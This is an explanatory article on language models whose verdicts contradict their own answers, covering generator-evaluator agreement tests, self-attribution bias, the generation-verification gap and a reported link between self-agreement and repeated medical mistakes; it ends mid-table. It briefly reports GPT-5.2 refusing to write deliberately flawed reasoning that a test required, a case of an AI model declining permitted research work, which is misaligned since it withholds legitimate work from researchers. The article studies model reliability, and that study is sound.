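# Language models that disagree with themselves when asked to judge their own answers

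## What it means for a model to disagree with itself

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question and also judge whether an answer is right. A model's judgment sometimes contradicts its own answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but when given "7+8=15, True or False", it responded "False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a way of measuring how often models contradict themselves.

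That arithmetic error came from a 2023 model, but newer models still disagree with themselves. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that even frontier models may produce a response with high probability and then judge it incorrect. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that they differ widely in how often their judgments match their earlier output.

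A model is a generator when it produces an answer, a text or an action, and an evaluator when it judges one. Papers also call the evaluator a validator, verifier or judge. Its verdict may be a yes or no, a choice between options, or a score. The generator and evaluator are often the same model given two different prompts (the text a model receives as input).

### Two prompts, two computations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. After "what is 7+8", a good model gives "15" a high probability. After "7+8=15, True or False", the relevant probabilities are those of "True" and "False". The model uses the same learned parameters for both calculations, which is a reason to expect the results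 to agree. But the calculations have different inputs, and no step in the procedure compares their results.

Rodriguez and colleagues express the two roles as two probabilities. The generator probability is the probability that the model produces a given answer when prompted with the question. The evaluator probability is the probability that it responds "Yes" when shown the question and the answer and asked to judge them. The two can differ even in a model that doesn't contradict itself. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply. Both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are correct, so a good evaluator should accept each with a probability near 1. A generator cannot give both a probability near 1, because its probabilities over all possible answers must add up to 1, and the more common phrase will get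 the larger share. A low generator probability is therefore poor evidence that a model treats an answer as wrong.

To correct for this, Rodriguez and colleagues also measure how likely the model is to give the same answer after a request for a *wrong* one. For an idealised agent whose answers and verdicts come from a single set of beliefs, they prove that

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

Here p_V is the evaluator's probability of "Yes", p_G the probability of the answer after a request for a correct one, and p_G′ its probability after a request for an incorrect one. The factor r adjusts for how readily the agent would use the phrase in each situation, and Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as roughly 1. In an invented example, "heart attack" has a p_G of 0.6 and a p_G′ of 0.006, while "myocardial infarction" has 0.1 and 0.001. Because p_G/p_G′ is 100 for both phrases, a consistent evaluator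 should accept either with a probability of about 0.99. Real models are not such agents and, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, have no internally consistent set of beliefs behind their answers, but the formula still gives a standard to measure them against.

A conversation also reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains how software joins the messages together, often inserting special tokens to mark which turns came from the user and which from the model. Formats vary, even between two models built on the same base. Developers can also write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue from there, so text marked as the model's may not have been generated by it.

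The model does not store a private record of what it wrote. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so an earlier answer can influence a later verdict only if the new input includes it. For reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the final answer, developers can send back the earlier reasoning too. An evaluator may receive an answer in its original conversation, labelled as the model's own, or in a fresh context, a new conversation that leaves out the exchange that produced it.

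The output also depends on chance, because software usually chooses the next token at random according to the probabilities. A token with probability 0.7 is chosen about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes it. Even then, commercial services can return different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together.

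The effect on verdicts can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. The rate is probably higher than in ordinary use because Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may come from order rather than sampling. Scores for single answers are unstable too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated each answer ten times, and one rating in five, often more, differed from the most frequent one. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low reliability under identical prompts and settings. Newer and larger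 models did better but often still fell short of the usual standards.

An experimenter who asks for one answer and one verdict will therefore record some disagreement from noise alone. Asking for the verdict several times and taking the majority reduces this noise. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 with an average probability of 95%.

### Four kinds of disagreement

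The statement that a model disagrees with itself can refer to four different findings, and each calls for a different experiment.

A model may reject its own answer. One way Mancoridis and Hitzig test for this is to ask a model to alter a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct option, and then to solve the altered question. A model can answer the original question correctly, make the alteration properly, and then fail to choose "none of the above". The test needs no outside answer key because it compares the model's final choice with the option it was trying to make correct.

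A model may also judge the same text differently depending on who seems to have written it. To test this, experimenters keep the text fixed and change its apparent source. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), for example, changes only the role marker around a passage. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the model's own turn than when a user presents it in a fresh context. They call this self-attribution bias and distinguish it from self-preference, in which a judge scores its own outputs above other models' outputs by more than their quality warrants. Self-attribution bias concerns a single text rather than a comparison between texts, and it can arise, though usually more weakly, when somebody else wrote the text.

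A model's verdict can change with the wording of the question, even when the content and its apparent author stay the same. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, asks each question in many phrasings, some plain and some negated, each naming either the correct answer or a wrong one. Under its strictest score, a model gets credit only if it answers every variant correctly. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models generally objected less to a false statement when a supposed professor asked for academic papers about it than when the prompt asked whether it was true. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges of other systems' work and found that a line asserting a fault changed the verdict far more than a line asking the judge to check for that fault.

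Finally, a model may be better at judging answers than at producing them, or the reverse. This difference is called the generation-verification gap, and measuring it requires a standard of correctness for both tasks. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, illustrate it with the question "How old is the current king of France?" It is fairly easy to recognize "There is no king of France" as a suitable reply, but producing it requires noticing the false assumption, deciding to challenge it and finding the words. Across three tasks and 14 models, they found many models more accurate as judges than as producers. The gap can also run the other way. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that a model's ability to generate may exceed its ability to understand, and reported support for this in both language and images, with variation between tasks.

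A model that evaluates well may not be basing its verdicts on what it would generate. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly ranked such sentences as people do, below coherent sentences and above plain contradictions. Zheng and colleagues then described a speaker whose evidence shows that something is true but who believes the opposite. Asked what this speaker could say, the models chose only the denial of what the evidence shows. Asked who could say the odd sentence, they included this speaker, so their judgements of the sentence did not follow from their own choices about what to say.

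The 7+8 exchange alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. ChatGPT might have called the equation false whoever had written it. It might have answered yes to "Is 15 the sum of 7 and 8?", or said "True" on a second run. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated trials that change only one thing at a time.

All four differ from what much of the literature calls self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the term refers to a method for getting better answers by sampling many chains of reasoning for one question, for example 40, and keeping the most common final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also defines it as a majority vote. Every sample comes from the generator and the model never judges an answer, so it could answer 15 all 40 times and still reject "7+8=15". But Mancoridis and Hitzig use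 "self-consistency" for the match between generator and evaluator, so readers can't tell from the word alone what a paper measured.

### Agreement and accuracy

Generator-evaluator agreement is how often a model's verdict fits what it was trying to do when it produced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Verdict accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Consider a model that tries to answer 100 questions correctly and succeeds on 80. The same model then judges all 100 answers, with these invented results:

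| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Since every answer was meant to be correct, each acceptance counts as agreement, and agreement is 84%. The evaluator correctly accepts 72 right answers and correctly rejects 8 wrong ones, so verdict accuracy is 80%. The generator is also right 80% of the time, so by that measure the model is equally good at both roles, but it still rejects 16 of its own answers.

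An evaluator that always says yes would raise agreement to 100% and leave verdict accuracy at 80%, but its verdicts would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With the original evaluator, an accepted answer has an 86% chance of being right (72 of 84), and a rejected one has only a 50% chance (8 of 16). With the evaluator that always says yes, an accepted answer has the same 80% chance of being right as an unchecked one. A perfect evaluator would accept the 80 right answers and reject the 20 wrong ones, so its agreement would be 80%, lower than that of either flawed evaluator.

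One of Li and colleagues' remedies for an evaluator that always says "correct" is to ask the generator at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer. The evaluator then agrees only if it accepts the answers meant to be correct and rejects those meant to be incorrect, so constant acceptance scores about 50%. A model can still agree with itself by being wrong in both roles. Mancoridis and Hitzig found signs of this in a medical setting, where models with higher agreement tended to reproduce more of the clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. This association across ten models does not show that agreement causes errors, but it is a good reason not to use agreement as a substitute for accuracy.

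The distinction matters in practice because many systems use a model's second answer to check its first. In self-critique, for example, a coding agent reviews its own change to a program before anyone runs it. In constitutional feedback, a model criticises or ranks answers using written principles, and developers train a model on the results. Model judges grade outputs in place of human graders, and sometimes grade their own. Each of these checks is only as useful as its verdicts are accurate. A system that kept only the accepted answers in the table would discard 8 right answers along with 8 wrong ones, and would pass on 12 wrong answers as checked work.

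## Tests that ask for an answer and then for a verdict on it

Researchers usually measure generator-evaluator agreement by asking a model for an answer and then asking the same model to judge it. Li and colleagues set out this design in 2023. The model first receives a generator query, such as a request to make a sentence more humorous, and replies with a rewrite. Software then copies the rewrite into a second prompt, the evaluator query, with the question of whether it is more humorous than the original. The model's reply is its verdict.

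In some tasks, Li and colleagues randomly asked the model for either a right or a wrong answer, so that it could not score well by always judging its answer "True". An answer and its verdict count as consistent only if the verdict is "True" after a request for a right answer or "False" after a request for a wrong one. In other tasks, they asked the evaluator to choose between two texts, labelled A and B, and shuffled the order, so an evaluator that always picks A scores only about 50%.

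Shuffling deals with a preference for one position, but other shortcuts remain. In one example, the generator turns "The economy is bad" into a joke about lighting a fire with a dollar bill. The joke is much longer than the original, so an evaluator that always picked the longer text would agree with the generator here without judging the humour.

In June 2023, Li and colleagues evaluated three OpenAI models and one open model, Alpaca-30B. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs.

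| Task | What varied at random | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Add or subtract numbers of up to five digits | Right or wrong answer | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Change one number in an equation to reach a target (plan arithmetic) | Right or wrong answer | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Reply harmlessly to a harmful question | Harmless or harmful reply | – | – | – | 51.6 |
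| Keep to an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it | Order of options | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Answer trivia questions | Order of options | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Rewrite a sentence in a given style | Order of options | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Average | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

GPT-4 averaged 76% across five tasks. Li and colleagues left out the harmful-questions task for the OpenAI models because they gave the same stock reply to every question. Chance is 50%, so GPT-4's average is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. It scored far higher on trivia and style, but only 62% on plan arithmetic and barely above chance on keeping to a persona.

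A model that often disagrees with its own answers may still be a good evaluator. In one plan arithmetic problem, the model must change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 to bring the total to 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 works. If the model instead answers 4×7 + 3×11, which equals 61, and then judges that answer wrong, it has disagreed with itself but its verdict is correct.

Alpaca-30B's results on plan arithmetic suggest that most of its disagreement with itself came from bad answers that its evaluator was right to reject. When the model reasoned step by step, its evaluator was right 97% of the time, its generator was right only 44% of the time, and the two agreed in 71% of cases. This interpretation assumes that the generator nearly always succeeded on the easy half of the task, where it was asked for a wrong answer. A perfect evaluator would then agree with it in about 72% of cases, halfway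 between 44% and 100%, which is close to the actual 71%.

A model can give a wrong answer and then endorse it, but agreement was still some evidence that an answer was correct. On trivia questions, the score for matching the reference answer was 10% higher among consistent answers than among inconsistent ones. Li and colleagues then used agreement to filter training data.

The design covers only answers that the model itself produced, and it reduces agreement to a yes or no. *RankAlign* (2025) criticises both limits because a model that works as a judge may have to assess answers it would rarely have given. It argues that a model should be consistent between answering and judging across the whole range of candidate answers.

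### Twelve tests on ten newer models

In June 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig applied the paired design to their ten models, which came from five developers. The newest model dated from late 2025. The questions came from five benchmarks (standard question sets) covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. For each question, the model first had to name the one concept the answer relied on, such as Bayes' rule. The tests then used that concept or the question itself. They covered 491 concepts and 3,951 instances, where an instance is one test, one model and one question.

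Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded cases where a test made no sense. In 15% of the cases that reached the relevant check, the model named no usable concept. In 13% it got the original question wrong, and in 8% it refused to write the explanation a test required. GPT-5.2, for instance, would not give deliberately bad reasoning about how often a 56-year-old should exercise. The scores therefore cover only questions that a model could already handle, and the set of questions differs between models.

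The twelve tests fall into three families. Two tests have the model alter a multiple-choice question and then solve it. Four have it write an answer with a sound, flawed or incomplete explanation. The remaining six, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call ontological, concern examples and properties of a concept. The explanation and ontological tests all end in a yes or no:

| The generator has to write | The evaluator query asks | Agreement, all models |
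|---|---|---:|
| A right answer with right reasoning | Are both correct? | 83% |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | Is the answer correct but the reasoning wrong? | 79% |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Are both wrong? | 90% |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | Is the answer correct but the reasoning incomplete? | 46% |
| An example of the concept | Is this a valid example? | 94% |
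| A non-example of the concept | Is this an invalid example? | 83% |
| An example and attributes that it has | Is it a valid example with all these attributes? | 89% |
| An example and attributes, at least one of which it lacks | Does it lack any of these attributes? | 96% |
| A list of examples | Are they all valid? | 80% |
| A list of properties | Does the concept reliably have them all? | 89% |

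Raw percentages are hard to compare across tests, because guessing produces 50% agreement on a yes/no question and only 20% when one of five options is the agreeing choice. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore rescale each score:

corrected agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

Here C is the observed agreement and p is the agreement expected from guessing. Guessing scores 0, perfect agreement scores 1, and a negative score is worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with itself in 77% of the "none of the above" cases. With p = 0.2, its corrected score is (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.71. On a yes/no test, where p = 0.5, the same 77% would give 0.54, and the 46% for incomplete reasoning becomes −0.08.

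The correction assumes that a guessing model picks every option equally often, so it doesn't account for a model that tends to say "yes". In every row of the table, "yes" is the agreeing verdict, even when the generator has to write a non-example or a flawed explanation, because the evaluator query changes to match. A model that said "yes" to everything would get a corrected score of 1 on all ten tests. The randomisation that Li and colleagues used would have prevented this. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating agreement from a tendency to say yes needs more work.

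Some results do not fit such a tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with itself in only 39% of cases when it had to list attributes that an example has, but in 100% when it had to include one that the example lacks. It seems to be a strict evaluator. In both tests it usually judged that the attributes did not all hold, which lowered its agreement in the first test and raised it in the second.

The "none of the above" test has the model alter a multiple-choice question and solve the new version, rather than give a yes/no judgment of its own work. For example, given "What is 3 + 5?" with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11, the model might change the sum to 3 + 15 and add the option "none of the above". After it solves the altered question, another prompt asks it to identify which option it chose in its solution.

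GPT-5.2 had a corrected score of 0.13 on this test, equivalent to choosing the intended option about 30% of the time. With a standard error of 0.16, that is not clearly different from guessing. The samples were small, and the standard error on Gemini 2.5 Pro's 77% implies only about a dozen questions. The score also doesn't distinguish mistakes in altering the question from mistakes in solving it. If the altered question accidentally leaves one of the old options correct, a model that picks that option has solved the question properly but still counts as inconsistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked the format of a sample of outputs, but deliberately did not check whether the content was correct.

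Their example of an ontological failure comes from Gemini 2.5. The model had to give an example of a concept and list attributes that the example has. It chose the six-yard line at a soccer stadium and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, among other things. When asked in the evaluator query whether the example had all the listed attributes, the model answered no. Doubt about a single attribute is enough for a no, and "frequently observed" is vague enough for a person to hesitate over. The model may have applied a stricter standard to the phrase when judging it than when writing it.

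### Repeated runs

Some disagreement is noise, as the repeated verdicts in Yagubyan's study showed. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured this noise by running each of 200 instances five times with the same prompts and settings. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common outcome for that instance.

With two possible outcomes and five runs, the most common outcome must account for at least three runs, or 60%. If each outcome were a coin flip, the most common one would account for about 69% of runs on average. The observed figure is far above that, so most outcomes were repeatable.

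Disagreement was the most common outcome in 34 of the 200 instances, occurring in 87.6% of their runs. In the other 166, agreement occurred in 93.3% of runs. The disagreements were a little less stable, but chance cannot explain most of them. Stability also varied by test, averaging 85.9% on the incomplete-reasoning test, while verdicts on right answers with right reasoning never changed.

### The consistency dilemma

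A developer choosing between two otherwise similar models might prefer the one that agrees with itself more, since it should judge its own work by the same standards it used to produce it. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of medical errors to test whether such models are also more reliable.

The collection comes from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had one model play a patient and another a doctor, and used model judges to find the doctor's mistakes. In one conversation, the doctor model reported no major interactions between a proposed antidepressant and the patient's ibuprofen, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Another model then turned each mistake into a short patient message designed to provoke the same mistake. Medical experts reviewed a subset and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes.

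Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the confirmed mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and bleeding risk, and calculated the share of mistakes under each concept that each model repeated. They compared this share with the model's corrected agreement on the same concept, across 440 model-concept pairs. They adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions.

Models with higher corrected agreement repeated more of the known mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 in log-odds, with a p-value of 0.036 after allowing for related results from the same model or the same concept. A rise of 0.2 in corrected agreement therefore corresponds to multiplying the odds of repeating a mistake by e^(0.2 × 1.116), or about 1.25. For a model that repeats 60% of the mistakes, this would mean a rise to about 65%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because agreement is useful in automated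 work but went with more repeated mistakes.

When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts only within the same model, the link disappeared, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing that a model agrees with itself more about asthma than about epilepsy would not help predict which of the two it gets wrong. The dilemma appears only between models, and few models were compared. Mancoridis and Hitzig count ten but also report dropping Gemini 3 Pro from the clinical part, so the comparison rests on nine or ten models, even though there are 440 pairs.

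The data are also observational, and models differ in many ways besides agreement. GPT-4o judged its own wrong reasoning to be wrong every time, while GPT-5 did so in 47% of cases. GPT-4o handled 15% of the clinical questions correctly and GPT-5 44% in Proniakin and colleagues' results. That fits the dilemma, but GPT-4o is also the older and weaker model. The adjustment for exam accuracy may not capture such differences, because the models averaged 90% on the exam questions. Mistral Large fits less well, because it handled 13% of the clinical questions correctly but agreed with itself in 28% of cases when judging its own non-examples.

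Another problem is that Proniakin and colleagues kept a clinical question only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake, which they acknowledge biases the set against those two models. Mancoridis and Hitzig's sample includes both, and two shifted results out of nine or ten could matter. The experts confirmed the mistakes and the patient messages, but a model judged whether each tested model had repeated a mistake.

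Much of the effect also comes from the incomplete-reasoning test. Without it, the coefficient drops from 1.116 to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this test to medical triage, where models often give advice that is broadly right but leaves out urgent warnings. In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and advised emergency care only if further warning signs appeared.

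The parallel does not explain why the more consistent models would make more clinical mistakes. A model scores as consistent on this test when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete, so if overlooking gaps caused the mistakes, the more consistent models should have made fewer. A tendency to say yes would fit the result better. A model with that tendency would call its reasoning incomplete when asked, and might also go along with a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is anxiety. The tests cannot rule out this conjecture.

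### An earlier test without the "yes" problem

A year earlier, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) used a paired test that does penalise a model that accepts every answer. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of legend, if it answers questions about a concept in a way that would convince us a person understood it, and then misapplies the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they did not rhyme.

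Mancoridis and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures come from a mistaken but stable version of a concept or from conflicting versions of it. They asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, which gave 2,880 cases. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each text it had written was an example of the concept. The question was the same for examples and non-examples, so a model that always said yes would match what it had intended only half the time.

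The paper reports an incoherence score, which is twice the rate of disagreement. On a yes/no test, this equals 1 minus the agreement corrected for chance, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means guessing. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to read. The overall score of 0.22 means that models disagreed with themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o had the highest score of the nine models, 0.64, which means 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with itself in about 31% of cases overall and 52% on game theory, slightly worse than guessing. The post also points out that reasoning models did better. OpenAI's o3-mini disagreed with itself in under 2% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

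GPT-4o's 2025 result is hard to reconcile with the 2026 study, in which Mancoridis and Hitzig found that it agreed with itself almost perfectly on several ontological tests. A tendency to say yes would produce this pattern, because it would raise scores on the 2026 tests and lower them on half of the 2025 cases. But the concepts and prompts also differed, and the published scores do not separate examples from non-examples.

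### What disagreement proves without an answer key

None of these tests needs an answer key, so they are easy to run on any subject where a model can write something and then judge it. If a question has a definite answer, and a model tries to answer it correctly but then calls its answer incorrect, either the answer or the verdict is wrong. The model's error rates as generator and evaluator must therefore add up to at least its rate of disagreement. In 2023, GPT-4 disagreed with itself on 38% of plan arithmetic cases, so its two error rates must add up to at least 38 percentage points, though the test does not show how the errors divide between the two roles.

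In a second procedure based on the same reasoning, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer the new questions, and grade those answers. The models also had to plant a subtle error in each answer and grade the altered version. The disagreement rate averaged 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding because it excludes wrong answers that the grader accepts. The rate for o3-mini was 33%, even though the model almost never disagreed with itself about its own examples, possibly because a subtle planted error is harder to detect than a plain non-example. A model's low disagreement rate on one task is therefore weak evidence about its rate on another.

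The reasoning is weaker where the standard is loose. Two readers can disagree about whether a sentence is humorous, or whether a line on a pitch is "frequently observed", without either being wrong, and a model can switch between such interpretations from one prompt to the next.

High agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts doesn't guarantee that either is correct, because the model can make the same mistake in both roles. When the two disagree, someone has to check the answer against an independent source to find out which is wrong. To find mistakes made in both roles, someone also has to check a sample of the answers the model accepted.

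## Comparisons of skill at producing and skill at judging

Researchers measure the generation-verification gap by scoring a model's answers and its verdicts separately against an answer key. They often have the model judge content it did not write.

Judging an answer is commonly expected to be easier than producing one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains this by treating a reasoning problem as a network of statements linked by deductions. A model solving the problem has to find a route from the premises to the conclusion, while a model checking a solution only has to confirm that each link in a given route holds. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that any checker can also be used to produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing them one at a time, but this requires a search that checking alone does not. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives a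 separate reason based on memory, likening one kind of gap between producing and judging to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

These arguments are about what a task requires of a checker that checks the answer in full. They don't show whether a language model checks each step when asked for a verdict.

### Early evidence that models produce better than they judge

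In 2023, *The Generative AI Paradox* challenged the common expectation. Its hypothesis compares models with people. If a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person should be clearly better at understanding it. For a task t,

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g measures production, u measures understanding, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. The hypothesis can therefore hold even for a model that judges better than it produces, as long as that gap is larger in people.

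The paper splits this into two narrower hypotheses. The first is that models match or beat people at producing answers but do worse than people at selecting the right answer from a set. The second is that models struggle to answer simple questions about text they have generated, although people could answer such questions about their own writing.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the selection test on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and common-sense reasoning. On 10 of them, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at selecting them, and on 7 both models did. The human score for production came from the datasets' reference answers, which could be very short. Crowd workers who preferred GPT-4's answers often cited their length and detail.

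The gap widened when the wrong answers were harder to spot. On one summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the wrong ones were about other documents, but its accuracy fell to 19% when the wrong ones got only small details wrong. GPT-4 had written these harder summaries itself, from altered versions of the source, while people had written the right ones, so some of the fall may reflect a preference for GPT-4's style rather than a failure to see the error.

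In one test of the other hypothesis, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house. When asked how many times one of them, Bob, had sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once, although the story mentions years of sketching designs. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers did not measure how well people answer questions about their own texts, because they assumed that people would answer almost perfectly.

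In an appendix, the paper that named the paradox also reports the opposite pattern for precise constraints. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether a text met a requirement than at writing one that did. One task, for example, was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly but judged other models' answers correctly only 80% of the time on average, even though a guess is far more likely to be right on a yes-or-no verdict than on a trivia question. Its verdicts were 88% accurate on GPT-3.5's answers but 64% accurate on those of Vicuna-13b, a small model that often followed its answer with new questions. PaLM-2 was slightly better at judging (70%) than at answering (66%).

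GPT-4 accepted other models' correct answers about equally often whether or not it had answered the question correctly itself. Oh and colleagues' counts show that it accepted 79% of these answers on questions it had got right and 78% on questions it had got wrong, though the second group contains only 45 answers. The prompt asked for only a label, so GPT-4 could not work out its own answer in writing before giving a verdict.

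### Recognising an odd reply

Sieker and Zarrieß compared the two roles on the same items, treating the generator as a speaker and the evaluator as a listener. Their clearest comparison tested the choice between two words. People say "the sun" because there is only one, and "a sun" sounds odd. The test used German stories built on this contrast and a similar one between "both" and "all". The speaker filled a gap with one of two words, and the listener judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Guessing scores 50% in either role.

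Ten of the 14 models were better at judging sentences than at filling gaps in them. Qwen-3-14B judged 98% of sentences correctly but filled only 42% of the gaps correctly. Many models tended to write "a" whether or not it fitted, yet recognised the mistake in a finished sentence. The two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, filled every gap correctly but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly.

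The results on false assumptions are harder to interpret. As speakers, models answered political questions that contained a false claim, and had to challenge it. As listeners, they decided whether a reply accepted the claim, rejected it or was unclear. The listener's prompt stated the false claim, which removed much of the difficulty. The comparison covered only three models. Mistral-7B scored 2% as a speaker and 33% as a listener on one set of questions, but guessing among three labels would also give 33%. GPT-4o's results are better evidence. It scored 38% as a speaker and 63% as a listener on the harder set, but did slightly better as a speaker on the easier one.

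In the deduction task, speakers completed a conclusion with a colour and listeners judged whether a conclusion followed. LLaMA-8B scored 3% as a speaker and 51% as a listener, but the listener score is close to guessing, so the gap again overstates its skill at judging. GPT-5 was perfect in both roles, and no other model exceeded 56% as a listener. Some low scores, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's 5% as a listener, came from replies that didn't follow the required format.

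Averages cannot show whether a model produces well on the same items it judges well. For this, Sieker and Zarrieß calculate a conditional difference:

Δ = P(speaker correct | listener correct) − P(speaker correct | listener wrong)

A Δ near zero means that the model is about as likely to produce a correct answer to an item it misjudged as to one it judged correctly. For GPT-4o on the easier set of false claims, Δ was 94 percentage points, because it produced correct answers on 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of those it misjudged. On the small-word task, its Δ was −36 points, because it correctly filled 64% of the gaps it judged correctly and all of those it misjudged.

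Δ can be negative even if good judgement does not interfere with production. A model that habitually writes "a" will succeed on the items that call for "a". If its misjudgements are also mostly on those items, as the results suggest for some models, Δ will be negative. GPT-4o misjudged only 8% of the items, so half of the comparison depends on those few items.

### Checking a final answer

Many questions in mathematics and science have a single correct answer, and an evaluator can check a solution by working out that answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that models often do this. They had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and then judge one another's solutions, reasoning in writing before each verdict. They counted a verdict as right if it accepted a solution whose final answer was correct or rejected one whose final answer was wrong.

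Models that solved more problems generally judged better. Evaluators also accepted right answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, as one would expect if they were comparing each answer with their own. When evaluators wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, their own attempt contained a mistake 39% of the time.

How well evaluators caught wrong answers depended more on which model had made the error. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to spot, while stronger ones carry an early mistake consistently through to the end. An evaluator that solves the problem afresh can still catch such a mistake, unless it makes the same one.

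### Right answers with broken reasoning

An evaluator that compares answers can do well without reading the argument at all. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test that defeats this shortcut. They took maths problems with sound solutions, from school word problems to competition questions, and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They did this in four ways:

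- **Missing premise:** they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on something nobody has supplied.
- **Shuffled steps:** they put the steps in random order.
- **Missing step:** they deleted a step that the argument needs.
- **Circular reasoning:** they had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, write an argument that asserts its conclusion in academic language without deriving it.

This gave 1,001 solutions with flawed reasoning but right answers, which the researchers checked by hand. They also made two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. An evaluator that only compares answers will pass both controls but fail the main test.

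Graders gave each solution from 0 to 3 points, with 3 reserved for flawless work. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one. Nine reasoning models and 195 people used the same scale and the same six worked examples.

| Task | Nine reasoning models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
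| Grade flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
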